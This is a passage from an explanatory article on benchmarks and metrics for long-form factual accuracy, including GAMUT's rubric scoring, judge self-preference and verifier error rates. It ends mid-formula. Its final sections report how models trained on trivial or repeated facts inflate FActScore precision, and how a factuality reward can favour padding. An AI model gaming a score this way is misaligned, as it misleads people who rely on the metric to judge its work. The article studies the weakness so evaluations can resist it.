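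Recall here also depends heavily on the reference list. Liu and colleagues measured GPT-4o's recall at 77% on the chatbot prompts, where some of the reference facts came from its own answers, and at 17% on the Reddit prompts, where people wrote the reference answers.

### True statements in a false order

Suppose a company recalled a toy after two children were hurt. An account that puts the recall before the injuries suggests that the recall failed to protect the children. It contains the same two facts as the correct account, so a metric that checks each fact separately gives both accounts the same score.

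*Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) introduces MontageLie, a benchmark built from this kind of deception. Each of its 1,303 instances contains a source text and accounts to compare with it. The false accounts rearrange true statements from the source, at four levels of shuffling, without adding any explicit falsehood. The main measure is AUROC, the chance that an evaluator scores a randomly chosen truthful account above a randomly chosen false one.

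| Evaluator | AUROC |
|---|---|
| FActScore | 50.45% |
| Best existing evaluator | 64.23% |
| DoveScore, which also checks the order of events | 65.25% |

FActScore did no better than guessing, as expected from the test's design. DoveScore, the team's own metric, outperformed earlier claim-by-claim methods by over 8%, but the best existing evaluator of any kind by only one point. Even with a check for order, DoveScore would rank the false account higher about a third of the time. Because the lies were deliberately constructed, the test doesn't estimate how often models make such errors on their own.

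Checking larger pieces of text helps only if the pieces contain the relation. *ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) verifies simple sentences whole and uses the full sentence as context when checking the parts of complicated ones. That would preserve the condition on the gold price, but it would not reveal that two accurate sentences are in the wrong order.

### How Meta built the GAMUT questions

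In July 2026, Chen and colleagues at Meta AI published GAMUT, short for Grounded Assessment of Multimodal Factuality. It scores each answer against a rubric that lists what a complete answer should contain, which can include order and relations as well as facts. The benchmark has 1,813 questions about real images in 10 domains, including food, plants, vehicles and local places. People took about 80% of the images with smart glasses, so many objects are small, blurred or partly hidden. One question, about a photograph of jollof rice, asks what the dish is, what its key ingredients are and how to prepare it.

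Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro proposed the questions. Two annotators reviewed each one independently, and a third settled disagreements. Questions that needed revision went through another round. In a separate pass, a language model filtered out questions that only someone who already recognised the object would ask, such as how a car's turbocharger improves on the previous generation.

Gemini researched each question on the web, drafted a rubric with supporting quotations, then checked its draft and searched again for gaps. A small in-house team revised the rubric, Gemini refined it, and the team revised it again. Chen and colleagues used an in-house team because a general pool of annotators could not improve on Gemini's drafts. They dropped the few questions for which they could not produce a sound rubric.

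### Five types of item

A rubric starts as a set of items, each with a type and an importance tier. "Answer-critical" content must appear in a correct answer, "valuable" content meaningfully improves the answer, and "context" is helpful background. Fixed rules then turn each item into checks that a model can grade one at a time.

| Item type | Example | Checks it becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Simple knowledge | The name of the dish | One check |
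| Strict list | Its core ingredients, all required | One check per ingredient |
| Flexible list | Dishes that use a given ingredient | A minimum number to mention, plus extra credit one tier lower |
| Process | The steps of a recipe | One check per step, plus a check of the order |
| Relationship | Why a lead-based glaze runs in the kiln | One check for the related thing, plus one per aspect of the connection |

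The flexible list is for questions with many good answers. For an answer-critical list of seven dishes, the rules produce one answer-critical check, "mention at least 2 of the following", and seven valuable checks, one for each dish. Two answers that name different pairs of dishes then score the same. For lists of more than seven items, higher thresholds replace the individual checks, so that a long list does not add too many checks to the rubric.

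For a process, the order check covers only the steps that the answer mentions. An answer that skips a step fails the check for that step but can still pass on order. If some steps are optional, a second check, one tier lower, covers the order of the full sequence. A list or process can also include a "meta-insight", such as that all versions of a dish use some kind of red meat.

Flexible lists appear in 86% of the rubrics and strict lists in 49%. Processes appear in 17% and relationships in 6%, so most questions do not test the errors that MontageLie and VeriFact expose. GAMUT has no separate type for conditions, although a relationship can describe how one property depends on another, such as how the price of gold depends on demand for jewellery.

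### From checks to a score

The average rubric has 15.2 checks: 5.9 answer-critical, 5.8 valuable and 3.5 context. A language model acts as judge and gives one of four verdicts on each check. If the rubric requires the plant species *Daviesia longifolia*, an answer with that name meets the check, and "a Daviesia species" partially meets it. An answer that names a plant from another genus contradicts it, and an answer that never identifies the plant leaves it missing. The score for a tier is

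tier score = (M + 0.5P − 2C) / (M + P + S + 2C)

where M is the number of checks met, P the number partially met, S the number missing and C the number contradicted. It ranges from −1 to 1. The total combines the three tiers:

GAMUT score = 0.6 × answer-critical + 0.3 × valuable + 0.1 × context

If a tier has no checks, the other tiers share its weight. With three checks in each tier, an answer that meets them all scores 1.0. If the answer contradicts one answer-critical check, then M = 2 and C = 1, so that tier scores (2 − 2) / (2 + 2) = 0 and the total falls to 0 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. If the answer only omits that content, the tier scores 2/3 and the total is 0.8.

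| Change to one check | Answer-critical | Valuable | Context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partially met | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Missing | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Contradicted | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.90 |

When each tier has the same number of checks, an answer-critical error lowers the score six times as much as a context error. In this example, a contradiction also lowers the score three times as much as an omission.

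The formula gives each of the four planet answers a different score. Suppose the rubric has one answer-critical check, for the number eight, three valuable checks, and three context checks, one of which is that Jupiter is the largest planet. The fully correct answer scores 1.0. The answer that gives no number scores 0.4, and the one that says "nine" scores −0.2. The answer that says "eight" but calls Saturn the largest planet scores 0.9.

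An error still counts for less when its tier has more checks. If an answer contradicts one of n answer-critical checks and meets all the others, its total falls by 0.6 × 4 / (n + 1). On a 100-point scale, that is 34 points with six such checks, which is close to the average number, and 18 points with twelve. The size of the loss therefore depends on how finely the rubric divides the essential content, whereas in claim-by-claim checking it depends on how much the model writes.

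Verdicts on order can be equally important. When an answer meets five of six answer-critical checks and the sixth is for the order of the steps, a reversal lowers the score by 34 points if the judge calls it a contradiction and by 10 if the judge records the correct order as missing. The judge's instructions reserve "contradicts" for errors that would mislead the reader, so a judge could sometimes justify either verdict.

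### Results for 14 models

Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was also the judge, scored highest, at 58.7%. The table shows the total score, the share of checks with each of three verdicts, and the score on a text-only version. Partially met checks make up the remaining 9% to 14%.

| Model | GAMUT score | Met | Missing | Contradicted | Text-only score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.7 | 55.2 | 29.2 | 4.1 | 73.7 |
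| Gemini 3 Flash | 57.9 | 54.9 | 28.5 | 4.5 | 70.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 53.1 | 45.3 | 38.6 | 2.6 | 59.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.8 | 52.1 | 30.5 | 5.9 | 66.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50.5 | 49.2 | 32.6 | 5.2 | 62.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 42.6 | 39.5 | 42.0 | 4.5 | 58.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41.5 | 38.4 | 43.2 | 4.9 | 53.8 |
| GPT-4o | 34.2 | 29.7 | 54.3 | 3.4 | 56.5 |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 33.0 | 39.4 | 39.8 | 8.7 | 47.2 |
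| Llama 4 Maverick | 18.3 | 22.9 | 57.9 | 7.6 | 36.5 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 14.1 | 21.1 | 59.3 | 8.3 | 27.8 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 13.7 | 27.3 | 50.7 | 11.5 | 23.4 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 11.8 | 17.8 | 65.1 | 7.2 | 25.2 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 5.1 | 14.2 | 68.3 | 8.3 | 17.7 |

Omissions are far more common than contradictions for every model, but contradictions are still frequent when counted per answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro contradicted 4.1% of checks. At about 15 checks per question, that is roughly six contradictions per ten answers.

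The scoring rules change the ranking. GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-VL 235B met almost the same share of checks, but GPT-5.4 scored nearly 10 points higher. Claude Opus 4.8 met fewer checks than Gemini 2.5 Pro but ranked above it.

Most of this comes from the penalty for contradictions. The published tier scores imply that weighting the three tiers equally would swap only two neighbouring pairs: GPT-4o with Qwen3-VL 235B, and Llama 4 Scout with Qwen3-VL 8B. If every check counted equally and a contradiction were penalised no more than an omission, Claude Opus 4.8 would fall from third to fifth, Qwen3-VL 235B would rise from ninth to seventh, and Qwen3-VL 8B would rise from twelfth to tenth. The importance tiers therefore have little effect on these models' averages, though they matter greatly for an individual answer like the one about nine planets.

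The text-only version names the object in the question and removes the check for identifying it. It also drops seven questions that make no sense without the image, leaving 1,806. Scores rose by an average of 14 points. Chen and colleagues describe the drop in score from having to recognise the object as roughly constant across models, but the gain from naming it ranged from 7 points for Claude Opus 4.8 to 22 for GPT-4o. Claude Opus 4.8 fell from third place to fifth. Even with the object named, the best score was 73.7%, so poor recognition explains only part of the missing content.

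### Agreement between judges

Chen and colleagues repeated the grading with Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3-VL 235B as judges. Claude produced the same ranking as Gemini, and every score was within 1.8 points of Gemini's. Claude and Gemini each scored their own answers within 0.3 points of the other's score, which is good evidence that neither favours its own answers when applying a fixed rubric.

The Qwen judge gave all 14 models higher scores than the Gemini judge did. The gap was largest for its own answers, at 11.0 points, followed by 9.3 points for Qwen3-VL 8B, from the same family. It averaged 6.5 points for the other twelve models. Under the Qwen judge, the smaller Qwen model overtook both Llama 4 models. These scores do not support Chen and colleagues' statement that no judge favours its own answers. The Qwen judge may favour Qwen models, or it may overlook contradictions, which would help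 the Qwen models most because their answers contained the most contradictions.

Evidence of self-preference bias with other rubrics is mixed. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) used coding tests whose results a program could verify. GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to pass its own failed work as failed work from unrelated models. On the medical criteria of HealthBench, it overestimated its own score by about 4 points relative to a panel of judges, and across models the bias shifted scores by up to 10 points. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found no such bias between judges from two model families, with gaps of at most 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1, but it tested only one model per family.

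Judges can also agree and still be wrong, and Chen and colleagues do not report comparing any verdicts with those of people. Changing the judge would not expose a bias in the rubrics either, because every judge grades against the same list of facts. Gemini 3.1 Pro drafted the rubrics, so they may favour the facts that a Gemini model would choose to mention. Three of the top four models are from the Gemini family. As with the edited TREC nuggets, human revision reduces the risk of bias but may not remove it.

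People wrote the rubrics for Google's FACTS Multimodal benchmark, so it offers a partial check on GAMUT's ranking. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) reports that two Gemini models also covered more of the essential facts on that benchmark than the other models did. The Gemini models' lead on GAMUT may therefore be real, although a benchmark from a company without a model in the ranking would be better evidence.

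### False statements outside the rubric

GAMUT records a contradiction only when an answer conflicts with one of its checks, so, like nugget matching, it can miss invented details. For example, under its rule for flexible lists, naming a dish outside the list "neither helps nor hurts". This avoids penalizing a valid dish that the list omits, but it also leaves an invented one unpenalized. In Farrow and colleagues' test, answers often tied on HealthBench's criteria, which shows how much this gap can matter.

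FACTS Multimodal checks for a wider range of contradictions. Its rubrics divide facts into essential and non-essential, and the judge gives separate verdicts on whether an answer covers the essential facts and whether anything in it contradicts the rubric, the image or common knowledge. An answer counts as accurate only if it passes both checks, so errors outside the rubric can make it fail.

The drawback is that a trivial error can fail a good answer. One model's description of a mural covered all four essential facts but said the artist's name was in white on the mural, when it was in black below the mural. The judge found a contradiction, so the whole answer counted as inaccurate. GAMUT would have taken off only a few points for a mistake in the context tier.

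Searching the whole answer for contradictions is also error-prone. Cheng and colleagues compared their judge with annotators who had read each answer sentence by sentence. The judge caught 78% of the answers in which the annotators found a contradiction, but the annotators found none in 37% of the answers it flagged. A combined method could use GAMUT's checks for the central content and claim-by-claim checking for everything else, but the claim-by-claim step would still produce false alarms.

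### Chosen weights and human labour

Chen and colleagues set the tier weights so that an answer with only the answer-critical content would reach "roughly a passing score". They also chose to give partial answers half credit and contradictions a double penalty, but they do not test whether readers would rank answers the same way. A patient asking about a drug dose might want the penalty for a contradiction to be far more than twice the value of a missing fact, while someone curious about a building might not mind a wrong date.

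The GAMUT paper doesn't report any tests with planted errors either, so the claim that GAMUT separates central errors from minor ones rests on the formula and the tier labels. If the reviewers put a key fact in the context tier, an answer that contradicted it would lose at most 20 points, as long as another tier had checks with the usual weights.

The rubrics take a lot of work to make. Reviewers had to pass a quiz, practise on examples and attend two 45-minute training sessions before revising any. Chen and colleagues do not say how long each rubric took. If each took an hour, as editing a list of nuggets did for TREC assessors, one round of revision for the whole benchmark would take about 1,800 hours. The same rubrics can grade any number of models, but each new question needs a new rubric, so the method is better suited to a fixed benchmark than to everyday chatbot questions.

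## Tests on real errors labelled by people

Planted errors show how a score responds to a known fault, but the errors models make on their own can be much harder to find, as they were in the image captions of *DetailVerifyBench*. To test a metric on these errors, people must read what a model wrote, compare it with evidence and label each claim. The tester can then count how many unsupported claims a verifier misses and how many supported ones it rejects.

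### LLM-AggreFact

*MiniCheck* (2024) introduced LLM-AggreFact, a test for verifiers that combines human-labelled datasets, originally 10 and now 11. Each item has a document, a claim and a label for whether the document supports the claim. Most claims are whole sentences from summaries or from the answers of chatbots and search engines, and nobody planted errors in them.

The labels record whether a claim is supported, which can differ from whether it is true. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) compares automatic labels with human judgements of 900 question-answer pairs. In this comparison, methods that require strict agreement with a reference text mostly err by flagging correct answers.

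Godbole and Jia (2025), in *Verify with Caution*, tested five verifiers on LLM-AggreFact: OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and three small models from the MiniCheck series, which specialise in checking claims. They split one dataset, RAGTruth, into its four parts, which makes 14 datasets. Their measures are:

True positive rate = supported claims accepted / all supported claims

True negative rate = unsupported claims rejected / all unsupported claims

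Balanced accuracy = (true positive rate + true negative rate) / 2

"Positive" here means supported, so a false positive is an unsupported claim that the verifier marked as supported. Suppose the evidence supports 80 of 100 claims, and two verifiers check them all.

| Verifier | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims rejected | Balanced accuracy | Claims flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 76 of 80 (95%) | 11 of 20 (55%) | 75% | 15 |
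| B | 60 of 80 (75%) | 15 of 20 (75%) | 75% | 35 |

A verifier that accepted everything would judge 80% of the claims correctly, but its balanced accuracy would be 50%. Balanced accuracy also hides differences between verifiers. A and B have the same balanced accuracy, but A's verdicts would give an error rate of 15% and B's would give 35%.

### Equal accuracy, different verdicts

The real verifiers differ in the same way. The table gives averages over the 14 datasets.

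| Verifier | Unsupported claims missed | Supported claims rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 34.1% | 12.1% | 76.9% |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | 30.6% | 16.0% | 76.7% |
| MiniCheck-RoBERTa | 24.4% | 29.0% | 73.3% |
| MiniCheck-FT5 | 30.6% | 23.8% | 72.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34.7% | 21.0% | 72.2% |

The results behind these averages vary widely. GPT-4 Turbo missed 14.5% of unsupported claims in one set of ChatGPT answers and 71.2% in a set of news summaries, where a whole summary of about three sentences counted as one claim.

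The top two verifiers are practically tied. Godbole and Jia also report averages of 77.4% for Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B and 76.2% for GPT-4 Turbo, and the order reverses in the table, where RAGTruth counts as four datasets. Yet they often flagged different claims. Godbole and Jia divided the number of claims that both flagged by the number that at least one flagged, and the result was below 50% on 5 of the 14 datasets and below 65% on 9. This measure is strict. If each verifier flags 20 claims and 13 are the same, the overlap is 13/27, or 48%. Still, a developer studying a model's errors would see a different set depending on which of the two verifiers they used.

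On ExpertQA, a set of answers to questions from specialists, GPT-4 Turbo was better at accepting supported claims (68%, against 53% for Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B) but worse at rejecting unsupported ones (53% against 67%). Balanced accuracy was 60.8% for GPT-4 Turbo and 60.0% for Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B.

### When one claim decides the verdict

The differences grow when a single unsupported claim makes a whole response count as wrong. TofuEval-MediaSum contains six systems' summaries of interviews. Two verifiers with almost the same balanced accuracy on the dataset (68.5% and 68.8%) led to opposite impressions of one of these systems.

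| | People | GPT-4 Turbo | MiniCheck-RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims | 19.2% | 6.3% | 31.4% |
| Summaries with an unsupported claim | 49.0% | 19.2% | 78.8% |

GPT-4 Turbo's underestimate grew from 12.9 points for claims to 29.8 points for summaries, and MiniCheck-RoBERTa's overestimate grew from 12.2 points to 29.8. Mistakes on individual claims add up here, as they do in VITAL's precision flag.

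GPT-4 Turbo also rated this system's summaries the best of the six, although people had found errors in more of them than in any other system's. The percentages imply only about 104 summaries per system, so the differences between systems could be due to chance. At claim level, people's labels showed no statistically significant difference between any two of the six systems, but GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts showed one for 5 of the 15 pairs. Across the eight datasets with enough systems to compare, its verdicts disagreed with people's labels about whether a difference was significant for 26% of pairs on average. No verifier significantly favoured the system that people had rated significantly worse.

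A small set of human labels can reduce these biases. On RAGTruth, Godbole and Jia adjusted Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B's threshold for accepting a claim until the error rate it estimated for one system matched the rate from human labels, then applied that threshold to the other five systems. For descriptions of businesses on Yelp, the average bias fell from 15.4 points to 6.0. This makes the estimated number of errors more accurate, but the verifier can still flag the wrong claims.

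### Mistakes in the human labels

Some of the apparent misses are labelling mistakes. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) re-examined 1,749 claims from 14 benchmarks, including all 11 in LLM-AggreFact. Four language models checked the claims, and a claim was kept for human review if a model disagreed with the human label and three other model-based checks approved that model's reasoning. Reviewers judged 117 of the 344 remaining claims to be mislabelled and 159 to be ambiguous. The models were clearly wrong on the other 68.

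In TofuEval-MediaSum, the equivalent of only 31 of 50 sampled claims labelled "unsupported" kept that label after the review. If that proportion held for the system in the table above, its share of unsupported claims would fall from 19.2% to about 12%, and GPT-4 Turbo's underestimate would shrink from 13 points to about 6. This adjustment is rough because Seo and colleagues first discarded many claims that were too vague to check, and their procedure could find a labelling mistake only where at least one model's verdict differed from the label.

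Human annotators also miss errors. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) describes a recheck of 500 summaries that annotators had judged consistent with their sources. A language model flagged possible errors, and people reviewed them and found inconsistencies in 128 of the summaries (26%).

Correcting labels can also change how verifiers rank. When Seo and colleagues fixed the mislabelled claims and removed the ambiguous ones, a 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck model fell from second to fifth among nine verifiers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stayed first, and OpenAI's o1 rose from third to second. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o1 are both newer than the models Godbole and Jia tested.

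### Copied sentences with one wrong word

Godbole and Jia also examined how verdicts vary with the wording of a claim. For each claim, they calculated the share of its adjacent word pairs that also appear in the source document. They divided the claims for each type of task into five groups by this share, from lowest to highest.

In summarization and long-form question answering, verifiers caught only about half of the unsupported claims in the group most similar to the source. They also rejected supported claims more often when the wording differed from the source. A verifier could therefore reject a faithful paraphrase and accept a copied sentence that contains a mistake.

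This matters because a key error can be a single word. "There are eight planets in the solar system" has seven pairs of neighbouring words. Changing "eight" to "nine" alters two of them, so five of the seven (71%) still match a source that contains the original sentence. Changing one word in the middle of a 21-word sentence leaves 18 of 20 pairs (90%) intact. Systems that search before answering often stay close to the wording of the pages they find, so they could make this kind of error in an otherwise correct answer.

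The result does not prove that similar wording misleads the verifiers, because unsupported claims that closely match a source tend to contain small errors, which would be hard to spot anyway. Some of these claims may also be mislabelled. Splitting an answer into short claims might help, since "There are nine planets" shares only one of its three word pairs with the source. However, *MiniCheck* found that splitting sentences further brought little overall improvement on LLM-AggreFact.

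Verifiers that read long documents in pieces can also reject supported claims, because a claim that combines facts from distant parts of a document may not be supported by any single piece. Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B rejected 15.7% of supported claims from Wikipedia when it read whole documents and 35.7% when it read them in pieces of about 500 words.

### FaStfact-Bench

LLM-AggreFact mostly pairs single sentences with a supplied document to check them against. A metric for long answers must also extract the claims and find the evidence. In *FaStfact*, Wan, Tan and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark that covers all of these steps. They took 20 questions from each of five sources and collected answers from GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5. The 400 answers average 465 words.

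Wan and colleagues had ten annotators review the claims that their own program, FaStfact, had extracted from the answers. The annotators added missing claims, removed redundant ones and corrected the verdicts. The team then compared five programs with the human labels, using a version of F1@K that sets K separately for each answer.

| Scored by | Average score |
|---|---|
| People | 0.792 |
| FaStfact | 0.780 |
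| VeriScore | 0.899 |
| ExpertQA's method | 0.919 |
| SAFE | 0.960 |
| FacTool | 0.987 |

The four older programs all scored the answers higher than people did. FaStfact came within 0.012 of the human score, partly because its errors cancelled out. It scored biographies higher than people did (0.677 against 0.522) and answers to a set of everyday writing and advice requests lower (0.774 against 0.889). The comparison may also favour FaStfact because the annotators started from its output.

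The time spent on labelling is unclear. Wan and colleagues report 10 to 16.5 hours per annotator, or about a minute per claim, but also more than 500 hours in total, which implies about four minutes per claim. Annotators who labelled the same answers agreed on 95% of the verdicts.

### Misses by newer verifiers

Two studies from 2026 used the FaStfact-Bench labels to test newer verifiers. Zheng and colleagues, who trained a verifier called EAVer, report the false support rate:

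False support rate = unsupported claims accepted / all unsupported claims

The false positive rate is the share of unsupported claims that a verifier accepts, or 100% minus the true negative rate. A verifier could reach 0% by rejecting every claim, so macro F1 is also reported. Macro F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for finding supported claims and one for finding unsupported ones, and a higher value is better.

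| Verifier | Searches for evidence | False support rate | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | No | 89.7% | 54.3 |
| SAFE | Yes | 65.6% | 62.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | No | 61.5% | 70.7 |
| VeriScore | Yes | 50.3% | 60.9 |
| FActScore | Yes | 47.4% | 64.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | No | 42.1% | 72.2 |
| VeriFastScore | Yes | 36.3% | 65.0 |
| EAVer, based on Qwen3-8B | Yes | 35.9% | 74.1 |

The untrained model that EAVer is based on missed 90% of unsupported claims, and training reduced this to 36%. Claude Opus 4.8, without search, missed fewer than FActScore, SAFE or VeriScore, which all used search and had GPT-4.1 judge the claims. Newer models may do better.

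These rates do not count an error as missed if the program never extracted it as a claim, because Zheng and colleagues scored a verdict only if the program's claim closely matched the wording of a human-approved claim. FActScore and VeriScore had extraction scores of 31 and 47 out of 100, partly because they split answers into too many small claims.

In the second study, Wang and colleagues mapped the claims back to 5,020 sentences from 380 of the answers. Evidence supported 82% of the sentences and contradicted 6%, and there was not enough evidence for the other 12%. They used these sentences to test their method, ElementCheck, which runs a second search on the uncertain parts of complicated sentences.

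| Method | Supported sentences accepted | Unsupported sentences caught | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, one check with 10 search results | 94.5% | 16.1% | 79.3% |
| GPT-4o mini, one check with 20 search results | 97.0% | 10.9% | 80.3% |
| GPT-4o mini with ElementCheck | 86.5% | 56.1% | 80.6% |
| GPT-5.1 with ElementCheck | 67.0% | 79.8% | 69.5% |

The first three methods have almost the same overall accuracy, but the share of unsupported sentences they catch ranges from 11% to 56%. Doubling the number of search results made GPT-4o mini miss more unsupported sentences. GPT-5.1 caught the most, but it also wrongly flagged a third of the supported sentences. Given the mix of supported and unsupported sentences in the dataset, about 35% of the sentences it flags would be unsupported, compared with 48% for GPT-4o mini with ElementCheck.

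Neither model was good at telling false sentences from unproven ones. With ElementCheck, each labelled only about a quarter of the contradicted sentences as contradicted. An answer of "nine planets" might therefore get the same verdict as an obscure detail that the search did not confirm.

Both studies rely on the same answers and annotators, so they are not independent evidence. But they do show that some verifiers newer than those Godbole and Jia tested are also weak at detecting unsupported claims.

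### How questions determine the number of errors

The number of errors in a test depends heavily on its questions. In FaStfact-Bench, people marked 7.6% of claims as unsupported in answers to the ExpertQA questions and 37.7% in biographies. The biography figure appears to include answers with no claims, counted as 0%. Excluding those answers would raise it to about 45%.

In *FACTORY*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for questions that produce many errors. They had language models write questions based on Wikipedia titles and kept those on which Llama models scored below 60% with VeriScore. Human annotators then removed or edited questions that were ambiguous, subjective or unanswerable, leaving 10,156. A "hard" set contains the 421 questions on which Claude and GPT models scored around 50%.

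To check the result without relying on VeriScore, people examined 100 sentences from each of six models on each set of questions, spending about 12 minutes per sentence. All six models could use retrieved documents.

| Questions | Approximate share of claims supported |
|---|---|
| LongFact | 90% |
| FactBench, hard set | 85% |
| FACTORY, all | 75% |
| FACTORY, hard set | 60% |

About 40% of the same models' claims were unsupported on FACTORY's hard set, compared with 10% on LongFact. Part of the difference may be due to the difficulty of finding evidence on obscure subjects, because claims that people could not confirm also count as unsupported. Older question sets also have faults. For example, LongFact includes a question about the role of the United States in the Treaty of Tordesillas, which Spain and Portugal signed in 1494, before the United States existed.

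How common errors are also affects how many flags are correct, as it did with VITAL's precision flag. The next table applies GPT-4 Turbo's average error rates on LLM-AggreFact to sets of claims with these two shares of errors.

| Claims that are unsupported | Claims the verifier would flag | Flags that would be correct |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17% | 38% |
| 40% | 34% | 78% |

The verifier overestimates the errors on the easy questions and underestimates them on the hard ones. The 30-point difference between the two sets shrinks to 16 points. In general,

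measured difference = true difference × (true positive rate + true negative rate − 1)

This assumes that both rates stay the same from one set to the next, but Godbole and Jia found that they often don't. A test with few errors also gives an imprecise estimate of how often a verifier misses them. At a 10% error rate, 500 claims include only about 50 unsupported ones.

### No labels for importance

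None of these tests shows whether verifiers miss important errors more often than minor ones. LLM-AggreFact labels each claim only as supported or unsupported. FaStfact-Bench and the sentence dataset that Wang and colleagues derived from it distinguish contradicted claims from unproven ones. Chen and colleagues had people mark claims as supported, unsupported or inconclusive. FaStfact-Bench also has the label "irrelevant", but annotators gave it to only 0.2% of claims, and that label does not separate vital claims from minor ones.

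An overall miss rate therefore places almost no limit on the miss rate for central errors. Suppose 20 of 100 unsupported claims are central to the answers, and a verifier misses 36 of the 100, as EAVer did. Those 36 could include all 20 central errors or none of them. The Japanese benchmark from Niwa and colleagues does label importance, and all six models were less reliable on central claims, which suggests that the misses may not be spread evenly.

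Adding importance labels to an existing dataset would take fairly little work. FaStfact-Bench has 922 sentences that are contradicted or unproven, so one person spending a minute on each could label them in about 15 hours. Several people would have to label them to show whether the labels were reliable. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), two annotators marked 176 and 154 errors in the same texts, but the passages they marked matched with an F1 of only 0.34, even when any overlap counted as a match. People who disagree this much about where the errors are may also disagree about which ones matter.

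## How true but irrelevant claims raise the score

Adding a true claim to an answer raises its factual precision even if the claim does not help the reader. If the evidence supports S of an answer's T claims, adding one more supported claim changes the score from S / T to (S + 1) / (T + 1), which is higher unless the score was already 100%. The planet answer that says "nine" scores 21/22, or 95.5%. Adding 22 true statements about telescopes raises this to 43/44, or 97.7%, which is higher than the score of the answer that gives the right number but calls Saturn the largest planet.

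### Trivial and repeated claims

In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show that a model can raise its precision without adding information by stating things that are true of almost anyone, or by repeating a safe fact in different words. An ordinary biography of the footballer Adil Rami scored 81.5% on FActScore. When they prompted for obvious facts about Rami, repeated in paraphrase, the response scored 100%.

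CORE is a filter that runs after a program has split an answer into claims and before a verifier checks them. It keeps the set of claims with the highest total weight, under two conditions. No kept claim may follow from another, and a minimum share of the kept claims must faithfully reflect the sentences they came from. The weight measures how surprising a claim is, given generic statements such as "this person exists" or "this person breathes":

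weight = the smallest value of −log P(claim | generic statement) over all the generic statements

A claim that is certain for any person has a weight of zero, and a cap removes claims that follow from the generic statements.

In one example, a short text about Rami yields nine claims, most of which repeat that he plays football. The only false claim is that he is a centre-forward (he is a defender). The other eight are true, so the text scores 89%. CORE keeps four claims, three of them true, and the score falls to 75%.

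Jiang and colleagues tested whether a model could learn these tricks. They wrote sample texts about five people, had the language model Mistral 7B produce more in the same style, and trained models on the results. The table gives the average precision, in per cent, of the biographies the trained models wrote.

| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with CORE |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, ordinary | 54.0 | 49.6 |
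| Mistral 7B, trained on trivial facts | 83.0 | 36.2 |
| Mistral 7B, trained on repetition | 78.0 | 21.9 |
| GPT-2, trained on trivial facts | 82.2 | 0.7 |
| GPT-2, trained on repetition | 35.4 | 5.4 |

Text from GPT-2, a small model from 2019, scored 28 points higher than ordinary Mistral biographies while stating almost nothing specific. The tricks raise scores less where ordinary answers already score well. Trivial facts raised Mistral's precision by about 7 points each on culture and geography, but by only 0.2 points on medical questions.

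The team also tested whether padding could hide errors. They took the supported claims from ordinary biographies, had GPT-3.5 Turbo make about half of them false, and merged the claims into new texts. These scored 47.7%, against 54.0% for the originals. Adding six trivial sentences raised the corrupted texts to 54.2%, and adding ten raised them to 57.0%. With CORE, the corrupted texts stayed between 41% and 43%, below the originals' 49.6%. However, the originals contained many unsupported claims, which the corrupted texts apparently left out. That would explain why falsifying about half of the remaining claims lowered the score by only about 6 points.

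CORE has drawbacks too. It lowered the precision of ordinary medical answers by 12 points, and Jiang and colleagues did not have people check whether it had discarded useful claims. Its weights also measure surprise rather than importance. The tilt of Uranus's axis, for example, may be more surprising than the number of planets without being more important. CORE uses the weights only to choose which claims to keep, and then counts each kept claim equally.

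Some metrics' scores rise even when the added text states no fact. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, appended phrases such as "the document discusses" to summaries. Scores from most of the smaller specialised models rose by 0.10 to 0.15, about as much as when people corrected real errors. GPT-4o mini, which they prompted to rate each summary, was much less affected. This weakness is in the verifier, so counting claims better would not remove it.

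### The FactGRPO reward

Filler matters more when developers use a metric as a reward, because training then favours whatever raises the score. Chen and colleagues built such a reward in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, and Amatya and colleagues call the method FactGRPO. During training, the model writes several answers to a question, VeriScore checks their claims, and the model becomes more likely to produce answers like the ones with the higher rewards. Each answer earns

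reward = S / (1 + T) + a × log(1 + S) + b × J

The first term is precision, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, and the second rewards detail. J is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to one from a reference model, and 0 otherwise. An answer in the wrong format gets −1. Chen and colleagues' main model uses a = 0 and b = 0.1, so relevance can add at most 0.1.

Nothing in the first term depends on what a claim is about. With a = 0, any additional supported claim raises the reward by

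(1 + T − S) / ((1 + T)(2 + T))

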